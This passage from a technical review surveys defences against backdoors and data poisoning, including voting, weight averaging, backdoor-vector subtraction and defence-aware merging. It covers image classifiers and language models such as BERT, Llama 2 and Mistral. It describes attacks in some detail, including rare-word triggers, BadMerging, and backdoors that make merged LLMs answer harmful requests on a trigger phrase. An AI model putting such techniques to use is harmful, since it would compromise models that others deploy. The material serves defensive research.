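- Agent subspace trains the same networks as agent indexing, but with the distance penalty (β = 0.05), and then deploys the centre of the region or averages the predictions of 1,000 sampled networks.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network with 15,722 parameters. Each cell shows attack success, then accuracy on triggered images, both in per cent. Activation clustering, an older method, searches each class for a suspicious cluster in the network's internal signals and removes the images in that cluster from the training data.

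| Defence | 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 / 12.5 | 28.5 / 13.5 | 21.0 / 11.5 |
| Activation clustering | 10.7 / 43.0 | 9.4 / 45.0 | 9.1 / 44.8 |
| Agent augmentation | 6.0 / 24.5 | 7.5 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 34.9 |
| Agent indexing | 5.5 / 32.0 | 9.0 / 49.5 | 10.4 / 55.8 |
| Agent subspace | 5.1 / 48.5 | 3.4 / 55.0 | 10.1 / 62.9 |

With ten attackers, all four defences reduced attack success to about the level of chance. They differed in how often the network classified triggered images correctly, and agent subspace did best on this measure. Datta and Shadbolt designed it for this purpose, because in their experiments interference between the backdoors already kept attack success low but left the network labelling triggered images more or less at random. They report a validation accuracy of 92% to 93% for the small network, but their results tables don't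 give each defence's accuracy on ordinary images, so we don't know how much, if at all, the repair reduces it.

Several variants failed. With ten attackers, accuracy on triggered images fell from 62.9% to 14.9% when the networks started from different random weights, and to 14.7% when the penalty pushed them apart. Training each network only on its own contributor's data gave 45.8%, and training the networks one after another gave 44.0%. Datta and Shadbolt also tried sampling positions inside the region during training, as Wortsman and colleagues had done, but the loss did not converge properly. They suspect that the parts of the network that handle different datasets interfered with each other. Their final method does not train the interior of the region directly.

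The variant with different starting weights produced a broken network that misclassified about 85% of triggered images. It would still have looked like the best repair if judged by attack success alone, because its attack success rate was 0.67%, far lower than agent subspace's.

The paper also offers a theorem that networks inside the region tend to classify triggered images more accurately. The proof sketch replaces the network with a linear function and measures distance differently from the training procedure, so it gives little assurance that the theorem holds for real networks.

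It is unclear how much agent subspace depends on backdoors interfering with each other. With ten contributors, each trigger appears in the training data of nine corners, so mixing the corners can't remove a backdoor just because some of them were trained without it. Either the corners learn the backdoor badly or it is lost when they are mixed. The backdoors in these experiments were weak to begin with, since two attackers who each poisoned 18% of the data succeeded only 39% of the time. Several of the backdoors that Alex and colleagues planted worked more than 90% of the time with about 1% of the data each. Agent subspace would need to be tested against backdoors that strong.

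Agent indexing doesn't need interference, because the network it selects was never trained on the sender's trigger. But it requires knowing who sent each input, and an attacker could bypass it by sending triggered images through someone else's account.

### Trusting models instead of data

Path repair uses clean data to fix a model that the defender distrusts. A defender can also do the reverse and use trusted models to limit what a model can learn from distrusted data. *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (Polly, 2026) does this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning that keeps a language model's own weights fixed and learns a compact update to them. People share these updates as small files called adapters.

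Polly collected 196 public adapters for the language model flan-t5-large and estimated the region of weight space that they span. Fine-tuning on new data can then move only within it. In symbols, the update is

u = u₀ + z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + z₁₂₈b₁₂₈

The starting point u₀ and the directions b come from the pool of adapters and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the 128 numbers z. The idea is that updates for legitimate tasks cluster in a small part of weight space, and that a poisoned task usually needs an update from outside it. This restriction prevents a backdoor from forming during fine-tuning but does not remove one already in the base model.

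On clean classification data, the restricted method did as well as ordinary LoRA. When an attacker inverted the training labels, ordinary LoRA gave the exact correct answer only 3% to 26% of the time, while the restricted method did so 62% to 96% of the time on tasks that the pool covered. The loss also stayed about 120 times higher on corrupted data than on clean data, so it could serve as a warning. On tasks that the pool covered poorly, ordinary fine-tuning did better.

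Polly also tested an adaptive attacker who optimised a backdoor within the permitted region. On one task, the attacker's target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, and the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 100% against ordinary LoRA. On the other, the target matched something that many of the adapters already did, and the attack succeeded 85% of the time. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because the region has to include weights that produce the outputs legitimate adapters often produce.

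All of this assumes that the pool is clean. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, users often install them after only a quick check, and poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in one. Even small adapters can carry backdoors. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes backdoors in adapters that change less than 0.88% of a model's parameters. If one of the 196 adapters had a backdoor, the region might include it, but it might not, because 196 points can span up to 195 dimensions and the method keeps only 128.

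A clean dataset is easier to check than a pool of models, because someone can look through 2,500 images but can't spot a backdoor by looking at an adapter's weights. But contamination probably does less harm in the pool. Triggered images in a clean set reward a network for keeping the backdoor, whereas a bad adapter only makes the backdoor reachable, and the new training data would still have to push the model towards it. The pool can also be reused across tasks, while a clean set has to resemble the task at hand, as the uneven results for the repaired CLIP encoder showed.

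### Votes instead of mixtures

Voting among separate networks requires neither a clean dataset nor a trusted model, but it does require a limit on how many training samples the attacker can touch. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned such a limit into a guarantee. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Assign each training sample to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
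2. Train one network on each group, with fixed random seeds, so that the same data always gives the same network.
3. Run all k networks on the input and return the class with the most votes.

An inserted or deleted sample changes only one group, so it changes only one network and at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

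r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − e) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the brackets mean rounding down, and e is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph, with 35 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 3 for other classes. Half of 35 − 12 is 11.5, so r = 11 (and it is still 11 if e = 1). Even if 11 poisoned samples each move a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", "stop sign" still wins 24 to 23. A twelfth could make it 23 to 24. Altering an existing sample instead of adding a new one counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two networks, so the guarantee covers only 5 altered samples.

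The defender can count the votes even when the training data is already poisoned. If the attacker made at most 11 insertions and deletions, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee only rules out the poison as the cause. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that this protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data.

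Averaging the weights of the 50 networks gives no such bound. Suppose that an attacker supplies the last network, knows the other 49, and wants the average to be some backdoored network w*. The attacker submits

w₅₀ = 50w* − (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₄₉)

and the average is exactly w*. In a vote, the same attacker would have had one vote in 50. An attacker who only poisons data can't choose w₅₀ so freely, but the averaging step still puts no limit on how far a poisoned sample can move the weights. Capping the size of each network's weights would limit the movement, but not how much a given movement changes the network's answer, since small changes to the weights can sometimes change the output a lot.

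The same problem affects the regions that Datta and Shadbolt built. With three attackers, all 1,000 sampled networks are mixtures of the same three corners, so one bad corner influences nearly all of them. Averaging their predictions is therefore not equivalent to a vote among 1,000 independent networks.

DPA's guarantee covers only small changes to the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. They certified at least half against 20 on GTSRB and more than 500 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the experiments of Alex and colleagues, the attack that altered the fewest images, Narcissus, changed 25, which counts as 50 insertions and deletions. The CIFAR-10 guarantee for a typical image would not cover that many, though the vote might still hold in practice.

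A larger k limits the damage each sample can do but gives each network less training data. With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 network would learn from about 1,000 images, and networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on 2,500 images reached only 50% clean accuracy. The computing time is more manageable. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet at reduced resolution, using narrower networks as k increased. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network, but classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

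*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each sample contribute to several networks in a structured way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture holds, DPA comes within a constant factor of that limit when its networks learn as efficiently from data as possible.

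DPA can't repair a downloaded model, because the defender must have the training data and train every network on it.

### Poisoning without a trigger

By the same arithmetic, DPA's guarantee also covers targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the network to misclassify a chosen input without a trigger.

The evidence for methods that work in weight space is more indirect. Zhao and colleagues' path corrected all four chosen errors in each of their main experiments, but their attacker had edited the weights, and errors created by poisoned data may be harder to remove. The inverted labels in Polly's experiments were poisoned data without a trigger, and restricting the update helped considerably. But that attack aimed to ruin a whole task rather than change the answer for one chosen photograph.

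Path repair might do better here than against a backdoor, because the attacker's chosen photograph has no trigger. The clean set may therefore contain similar images, and training on them would push the network towards the right label. But if the photograph is unusual for its class, the clean set may contain few images like it.

Researchers testing this would first have to show that the attack works on the unrepaired network. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* cites earlier work in which the success of many poisoning attacks depended greatly on the experimental settings. An attack on one photograph gives only one result, success or failure, whereas a backdoor test averages over thousands of triggered images. Measuring the attack's success rate to within a few percentage points would therefore take hundreds of target photographs, probably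 spread over many separately poisoned networks.

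## Averaging a suspect language model with other models

The path repairs described so far need clean data and a good deal of training. A simpler repair, which needs neither, is to download several other models built for the same task and average their weights with those of the suspect model. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed this for language models in *Here's a Free Lunch* and found that it can work even if every model in the average has a backdoor, provided that the backdoors differ.

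The repair relies on how people usually build language-model classifiers. They take a pre-trained model such as BERT, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and fine-tune it for their task. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in the same loss basin, so their plain average still works. With n models, the repaired weights are

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Arora and colleagues call this WAG, for weight average. WAG doesn't require training a path or choosing a position t, but all the models must have the same architecture and do the same task.

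Arora and colleagues describe their work as the first to remove backdoors by merging, but it has a close precedent. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced a random part of a backdoored BERT's weights with the original pre-trained weights, which they trusted. They also reset the representations of suspicious words, then fine-tuned the result on 64 clean examples. Across seven attacks on a sentiment classifier, average attack success fell from 100% to 16.6% and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 100%. WAG does not use fine-tuning, and the other models in the average don't have to be trustworthy.

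### Five poisoned classifiers and a clean one

The main experiments used BERT classifiers for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Arora and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data with one of five attacks, all with "negative" as the target label:

- BadNet inserts rare strings such as "cf" or "tq".
- InsertSent inserts the sentence "I watched this movie".
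- Syntactic rewrites the text to fit an unusual grammatical template.
- LWS replaces words with synonyms, using a program trained to choose them.
- BITE adds many words that the poisoned data associates with the target label.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to the same altered sentences.

| Attack | No repair | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Those five plus a clean model | Clean model alone |
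|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging a backdoored model with one clean model was not enough to defend against any of the attacks. Averaging the five backdoored models together worked much better, and adding a clean model to them helped only a little more. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% throughout.

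The 47.5% left for BITE is only 6.1 points above the rate for a clean model, which gives the attacker's label 41.4% of the time, presumably because the added words often change what the sentence means. The result for LWS is worse, at 10.5 points above the clean model.

Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model test on three other tasks. For sorting news stories by topic, attack success averaged 2.8%, close to the clean model's 2.1%. The gap was wider for detecting offensive posts (50.5% against 42.4%) and for judging whether a sentence answers a question (26.5% against 15.4%).

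Arora and colleagues compared WAG with four other defences. ABL and Z-Defense work on the poisoned training data, ONION deletes out-of-place words from inputs, and DAN is designed to detect triggered inputs from the model's internal signals. WAG had the lowest average attack success on film reviews and news. DAN did better on the other two tasks, but they point out that it requires knowing in advance how many of the inputs are poisoned.

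A defender may not find five other models trained on the same dataset. Arora and colleagues therefore averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on other kinds of reviews, from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. When they used all three, the BadNet attack succeeded 13.1% of the time and clean accuracy was about 91%. When they used only one, the result depended a lot on which model they chose. The InsertSent attack succeeded 99.4% of the time after averaging with the IMDb model, but only 23.9% with the Amazon model. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 91.6% and 91.8%.

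A more realistic test used eight sentiment models of unknown origin from Hugging Face and averaged the suspect model with each possible pair of them. Attack success fell substantially. Averaging six models also worked for larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, fine-tuned with LoRA. On SST-2, the BadNet attack then succeeded 7.0% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Mistral.

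### What the other models may contain

The other models can be clean or, in Arora and colleagues' words, "backdoored by other patterns", but they must not share the suspect model's backdoor. In their tests, each trigger was present in only one of the five or six models.

Zhao and colleagues' path could remove a backdoor that both endpoints had learned from the same poisoned dataset, because the defender trained the path on clean images. WAG has no such training, so it treats a backdoor that all the models share just like a skill they all share.

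The assumption could easily fail even if attackers don't coordinate, because several people might fine-tune their models on the same poisoned public dataset or start from the same poisoned base model. Arora and colleagues tested RIPPLEs, an attack that plants a backdoor in BERT's pre-trained weights before someone else fine-tunes them on clean data. They removed the backdoor by averaging the model with others that carried different backdoors. This result doesn't show what would happen if every available model descended from the poisoned version.

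### The arithmetic of dilution

Write each model's weights as the shared pre-trained weights θ₀ plus the change that fine-tuning made. Suppose that the first model's change consists of an ordinary part c₁ and a backdoor part b, and that the others have only ordinary parts. The average is

θ₀ + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N + b/N

Averaging shrinks the backdoor's change to the weights to 1/N of its size. A weaker trigger might still produce the wrong answer, so explaining why the attack stops working also requires a decision threshold.

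For a given input, let a model's margin be its score for the correct label minus its score for the attacker's label. The model answers correctly if the margin is positive. Suppose that each model has a margin of 2 on some review, and that adding the trigger lowers the suspect model's margin by 7. If averaging the weights has roughly the same effect as averaging the scores, the merged model's margin on the triggered review is 2 − 7/N:

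| Models averaged | Trigger's effect | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | −5.00 | attacker's |
| 2 | 3.50 | −1.50 | attacker's |
| 3 | 2.33 | −0.33 | attacker's |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | correct |

The fourth model weakens the trigger only slightly more, but enough to change the answer. Different inputs have different margins, so attack success over a test set should fall gradually as N increases.

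*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of this kind for an attack designed with merging in mind. The attack succeeded 91.67% of the time with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.67% with four and 4.17% with five, and it always failed with six or seven. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 prompts, but the drop from three models to four is too large to be sampling noise.

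More generally, let mᵢ be the margin of model i without the trigger and B the amount by which the trigger lowers the suspect's margin. The attack fails when

B < m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N

So the partners' confidence matters as well as their number, because a partner that is barely confident about the input adds little to the right-hand side. This might be why the IMDb model was so much less useful than the Amazon model, although Arora and colleagues did not measure margins. Longer training probably made B larger, which would fit another of their results. When they trained the backdoored model for nine epochs and its clean partner for only three, attack success after averaging was 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations of training times.

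#### Skills and shared backdoors

Averaging dilutes useful skills in the same way. Suppose only the suspect model can recognize sarcasm. On a sarcastic review, its margin is 2, while three other models each have a margin of −1. The average is (2 − 3)/4 = −0.25, so the merged model gets the review wrong. Skills that all the models share survive, because averaging equal contributions leaves them unchanged. WAG therefore works best when the models do the same task.

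Arora and colleagues illustrated both effects in tests on a text-generating model. They merged a model from a backdoor-detection competition, which produced a malicious string when triggered, with a clean model. The backdoored model was also worse at ordinary tasks. On Lambada, which tests the prediction of a passage's last word, it scored 50.0% against the clean model's 61.8%. The merged model scored 55.5%, almost exactly halfway. Attack success fell much further, from 98.5% to 2.0%. One would expect this if the backdoor has to clear a threshold to produce its string, while ordinary performance declines more gradually.

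If every model has the same backdoor change b, the average contains Nb/N = b, so the backdoor isn't diluted. If K of the N models have it, the backdoor keeps K/N of its strength. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on SST-2 using RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. Averaging one BadNet model with one InsertSent model left attack success at 56.3% for BadNet and 7.4% for InsertSent. Averaging two of each gave the same figures.

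The exact match suggests that each pair was two copies of one model. If so, the match was inevitable, because the average of A, A, B and B is the average of A and B. Models trained separately on the same poisoned data would have somewhat different weight changes. Averaging would keep what those changes have in common and dilute only the rest.

Li and colleagues also show that a backdoored partner can be worse than a clean one. In two-model averages on SST-2, the BadNet attack succeeded 39.3% of the time with a clean partner, but 56.3%, 63.9% and 74.0% of the time with partners that each had a different backdoor. Arora and colleagues had found that averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model and one clean one, but that comparison changed the number of models as well as their type. The backdoors in these tests had different triggers but the same target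 label, "negative". Perhaps training towards the same wrong label gave the models something in common that averaging preserved.

Averaging two backdoored models is often not enough to remove their backdoors. In Li and colleagues' tests on SST-2, average attack success after WAG ranged from 20.5% to 62.2% across six pairs of models, and from 9.2% to 20.7% with three models. Their own method takes each module whole from one of the models instead of averaging them, which is meant to break up the backdoor's route through the network. It reduced the worst two-model result from 62.2% to 40.4%, which is still too high to be safe.

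#### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

Dividing a weight change by N doesn't always divide its effect by N, because a network's layers multiply one another. For a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, Li and colleagues write the backdoor's effect as

W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

where W₁ and W₂ are the shared weights and the Δ terms are the backdoor's changes to them. If the other models are unchanged, averaging divides the first two terms by N and the third by N². Li and colleagues found that the third term is usually much smaller than the others, so 1/N is a good approximation here.

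For real networks, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build on the finding that averaging two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint roughly averages their internal features too. For a mixture with shares 1 − α and α, they bound the error of this approximation by

α(1 − α) λ d² / 2

where d is the distance between the two models' weights and λ is a limit on how sharply the features curve along the line between them. The bound is largest for an equal mixture, and doubling the distance quadruples it. The approximation should therefore hold well for lightly fine-tuned models and poorly for models that have moved far apart.

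### Isolating a backdoor's change to the weights

The dilution account treats the backdoor as a separate quantity b that one could in principle add or subtract. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, tried to measure it. They worked with CLIP image classifiers, not language models. They fine-tuned one copy on clean data and another on poisoned data for the same task, and subtracted:

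backdoor vector = backdoored weights − clean weights

When they added a growing multiple of this vector to a clean model, attack success rose sharply while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Averaging with clean models does the reverse, since it dilutes the vector. The steep rise is consistent with a threshold. They also averaged one model with an ordinary patch backdoor with nine clean ones. Attack success on the averaged model was 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on ImageNet100, and its clean accuracy matched that of an average of ten clean models.

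The subtraction also picks up ordinary differences between the two training runs, which can be large. The weight changes for models fine-tuned on the same task had a cosine similarity of about 0.55. If two such changes are equally long, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.95 times as long as either one. Much of a backdoor vector may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor, unless Pawlak and colleagues matched the two runs closely.

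Pawlak and colleagues then added two backdoor vectors to the same model. The second often strengthened the first attack, an effect they call positive transfer. Transfer was strong between triggers in different positions on the image, and weaker between attacks with different target classes. That fits the SST-2 results, where partners with the same target label made BadNet harder to remove. Transfer could also be uneven, with a small-trigger backdoor strengthening a larger-trigger one much more than the larger one strengthened it. The arithmetic is therefore incomplete, because it assumes that each backdoor shrinks independently of the others.

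Averaging also fails against triggers that exploit a weakness in the pre-trained model itself, because all the models in the average share that weakness. BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, uses such a trigger. It succeeded 27% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 84% on ImageNet100 after the backdoored model was averaged with nine clean ones.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that exploits transfer. The defender plants their own simple backdoor, computes its vector and subtracts a multiple of that vector from the merged model, hoping to weaken the unknown backdoor as well. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target. Against BadMerging, this lowered attack success from 27.3% to 16.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 65.3% on ImageNet100, while reducing clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Subtracting a larger multiple lowered attack success to 11.1% and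 50.7%, and reduced clean accuracy by about 0.7 points.

The ImageNet100 model is still unsafe after either version of the defence. Against a stronger attack that combines several backdoor vectors, the defence barely lowered attack success on ImageNet100, from 99.99% to 99.89%. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline. Its weak results suggest that different backdoors have something in common, but not enough for one to be used in place of another.

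### Subtracting the suspect model's own backdoor

A defender who has examples of the trigger can estimate the suspect's own backdoor change instead of a substitute. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which reinforces the backdoor.
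2. Subtract the suspect's weights from the copy's weights. The difference, τ, is an estimate of the backdoor's direction.
3. Move the suspect model the opposite way, to θ − ατ, and choose the size of the step, α, on a validation set.

The method assumes that clean and triggered behaviour depend on separate directions in weight space, so moving the weights along one direction mostly preserves the behaviour that depends on the other. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it on CLIP image classifiers for three datasets. They poisoned 3% of the training data and used 2,000 triggered images for the repair. In all nine tests, attack success fell from 91–100% to less than 2%, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 99.96% to 0.02% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 85.6%.

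The estimated direction also worked on other models. A vector computed from an ImageNet model cut attack success to 0.99% in a model trained to recognise scenes, which had the same patch trigger but a different target label. With a blended-noise trigger, the same kind of transfer left attack success at 5.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

The method can also repair a model after merging. In a merged model with the BadMerging backdoor, it reduced attack success from 99.92% to 0.05%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This is far better than Pawlak and colleagues achieved by subtracting a substitute backdoor, though the merges differed and Abdelraheem and colleagues had the real trigger.

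When defenders do not have the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues use DECREE, a program that searches for a small pattern that makes the suspect model represent different images similarly. They then use this pattern in place of the trigger. The table compares this method with two alternatives on a CLIP model they had backdoored using captioned photographs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent. CleanCLIP is a form of fine-tuning on clean data.

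| Repair | Patch | Blended noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 / 84.5 | 61.4 / 99.7 | 61.3 / 93.1 |
| CleanCLIP, 100,000 clean pairs | 51.4 / 4.1 | 51.0 / 0.1 | 51.1 / 0.0 |
| Subtraction, trigger known | 59.3 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 0.1 | 60.1 / 0.1 |
| Subtraction, trigger reconstructed | 60.3 / 0.3 | 55.6 / 0.9 | 56.9 / 0.6 |

Subtraction removed the backdoor with either kind of trigger and reduced accuracy less than CleanCLIP did. The reconstructed trigger was less reliable on a larger CLIP model, where the patch attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time. It did not help against BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised patch, because DECREE cannot detect that backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested only image and image-text models, so we don't yet know whether backdoors in language models separate as cleanly. Reconstructing a trigger may also be harder in text, where it could be a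 grammatical pattern or a choice of synonyms instead of a patch.

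## Backdoors that survive averaging

Most of the backdoors that averaging removed came from attackers who had not planned for it. An attacker who expects a merge can make a backdoor strong enough to work even after merging weakens it or, as BadMerging does, exploit a weakness that all the models share. Pawlak and colleagues averaged a backdoored CLIP image classifier with nine clean models and found that a strengthened attack still succeeded 97.2% of the time on CIFAR-100 and almost always on ImageNet100.

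### How many partners a defender needs

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested the language-model attack whose success dropped sharply when four models were averaged instead of three. The backdoor makes the merged model answer harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase.

| Models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
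|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's share of the average | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Attack success | 91.67% | 87.5% | 16.67% | 4.17% | 0% | 0% |

Against this attack, a defender would want at least five partners for the suspect model. With three, about one triggered request in six still gets a harmful answer, and an attacker can keep trying. Even where the measured success rate is zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% if this test used the same 120 requests as the main experiments.

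The partners must also be independent of the suspect. If one of the five partners carried the same backdoor, backdoored models would make up a third of the average, and the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time at that share.

Chen and colleagues did not optimise their attack for low merging weights, and they suggest that doing so could make it stronger. Five partners is therefore more like a minimum than a safe number. The strengthened attack on CLIP worked even when the backdoored model's share was only 10%, although backdoors may fade at different rates in image classifiers and language models.

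### Harm that appears only after merging

Testing each model before the merge can miss a bad one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the suspect model on its own refused every harmful test request, with or without the trigger. BEAT, a detector for this kind of backdoor, scored between 50% and 57% on the suspect models, where 50% is guessing, and between 94% and 100% on the merged models.

A merged model can be harmful without a trigger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, report that merged pairs of altered language models answered 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merged pairs of unaltered ones. The attacker had to supply both models. Alteration also raised the share of harmful requests that one Llama 2 model answered from 3.1% to 26.3%, which a defender who had the original could have noticed.

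It therefore makes sense to test the merged model as well as its components, and to repair it if necessary. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned merged models on 200 examples of safe behaviour, attack success fell from about 95% to between 3% and 25%, depending on the merging method. Fine-tuning the suspect model before the merge instead activated its dormant backdoor, which still worked at least 94% of the time after merging.

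### Resetting suspicious weights

Many merges combine models that do different tasks, so the defender may have only one model for each. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, propose a defence for this case called Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). It returns some of the weights to their pre-trained values:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁(m × τ₁) + … + λₙ(m × τₙ)

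Here θ₀ is the pre-trained model, τᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made for task i, and λᵢ sets how much of that change to include. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each weight. A value of 0 discards all the fine-tuning changes to that weight. DAM learns the mask by repeating three steps:

1. Adjust the λ values to make the merged model more confident on unlabelled test images.
2. For each task, compute a perturbation of the images to stand in for the unknown trigger.
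3. Adjust the mask to make the merged model confident on both the ordinary and the perturbed images.

The paper describes two masks, one for conflicts between tasks and one for backdoors, but the implementation uses a single mask trained for both. The defender needs the pre-trained weights and unlabelled images for every task, but does not need to know which models are compromised or what the trigger looks like.

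Step 3 rewards confidence rather than correctness, so a model that confidently gives the attacker's label also scores well. This may be one reason for the modest results.

Yang and colleagues merged six CLIP classifiers, two of which had backdoors. Those two classified satellite and aerial images from RESISC45 and EuroSAT. The table compares DAM with plain averaging and with the most accurate ordinary merging method.

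| Models | Accuracy, six tasks | Attack success, RESISC45 | Attack success, EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2% | 42.1% | 24.4% |
| Plain average | 71.5% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Best ordinary merge | 85.9% | 46.0% | 95.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 43.4% | 85.6% |

On RESISC45, DAM lowered attack success almost to the clean model's rate, but the ordinary merge had already come close. On EuroSAT, most of the backdoor survived. Attack success averaged over the two tasks fell from 70.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy dropped by 0.7 points. DAM helped more when four of the six models had backdoors, lowering attack success on those four tasks from 44.5% to 34.0% with about the same loss of accuracy.

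Merging can also spread a backdoor to a task whose own model was clean. On SVHN, the house-number task, the trigger produced the attacker's label 36.2% of the time in the separate clean model and 73.2% after plain averaging. With DAM, the rate was 47.1%.

Adding clean models reduced attack success more than the mask did. When Yang and colleagues added a second, clean model for each compromised task, attack success against DAM across all six tasks fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for separate clean models. Plain averaging with the same added models gave 29.5%. But a real defender doesn't know which tasks are compromised, so they would need an additional clean model for every task.

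When Yang and colleagues also added BadMerging, DAM's average attack success rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On EuroSAT, however, the existing backdoor already succeeded so often that another attack could not raise the rate much.

### Merging in a model that counteracts the backdoor

A defence from June 2026 adds a model instead of resetting weights. Zhu and colleagues train an "anti-backdoor" model from the same pre-trained weights and mix it with the suspect merged model:

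repaired weights = θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_merged + αΔ_anti

Each Δ is a model's difference from the pre-trained weights, so as α goes from 0 to 1, the result moves in a straight line from the suspect model to the anti-backdoor model. This resembles path repair, except that the defender trains the far endpoint instead of a control point.

The defender looks for directions in the suspect model's internal features that matter little for classifying clean images. They then learn a pattern that, when added to an image, strongly changes the features in those directions and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. They use images with this pattern in place of triggered ones and train the anti-backdoor model to classify them correctly. The training also takes account of mixtures along the line, so that the repair doesn't depend on one value of α.

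Zhu and colleagues' method uses more data than DAM does, in their case 10,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. In a merge of six image tasks, it cut BadMerging's success rate on the target task from 98.4% to 0.5%. Subtracting a substitute backdoor, as Pawlak and colleagues had proposed, left the rate at 64.2%.

Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100, everyday scenes or pets, but fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on EuroSAT and from 43.1% to 33.3% on German traffic signs. ImageNet consists mostly of everyday photographs, so the anti-backdoor model probably learned little about satellite images or road signs. Peng and colleagues' repaired CLIP encoder had a similar problem with tasks unlike its clean data.

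The method had a smaller advantage against LoBAM, an attack that uses low-rank fine-tuning. It reduced attack success to 3.8%. PAM, a general sharpness-aware defence, reduced it to 3.1%, but PAM's accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

Zhu and colleagues' adaptive test is more convincing than most because the adapted backdoor was harder to remove with all four other defences they tried, which is separate evidence that the attack was strong. With PAM, for example, attack success after repair rose from 4.4% to 18.1%. Their own method still reduced attack success from 99.96% to 2.4%, while average accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.1%.

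### Shrinking suspicious parts of an image generator

DAM needs a classifier's predictions, which an image generator doesn't produce. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a defence for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. A backdoored diffusion model produces an image the attacker chose when its starting noise contains the trigger.

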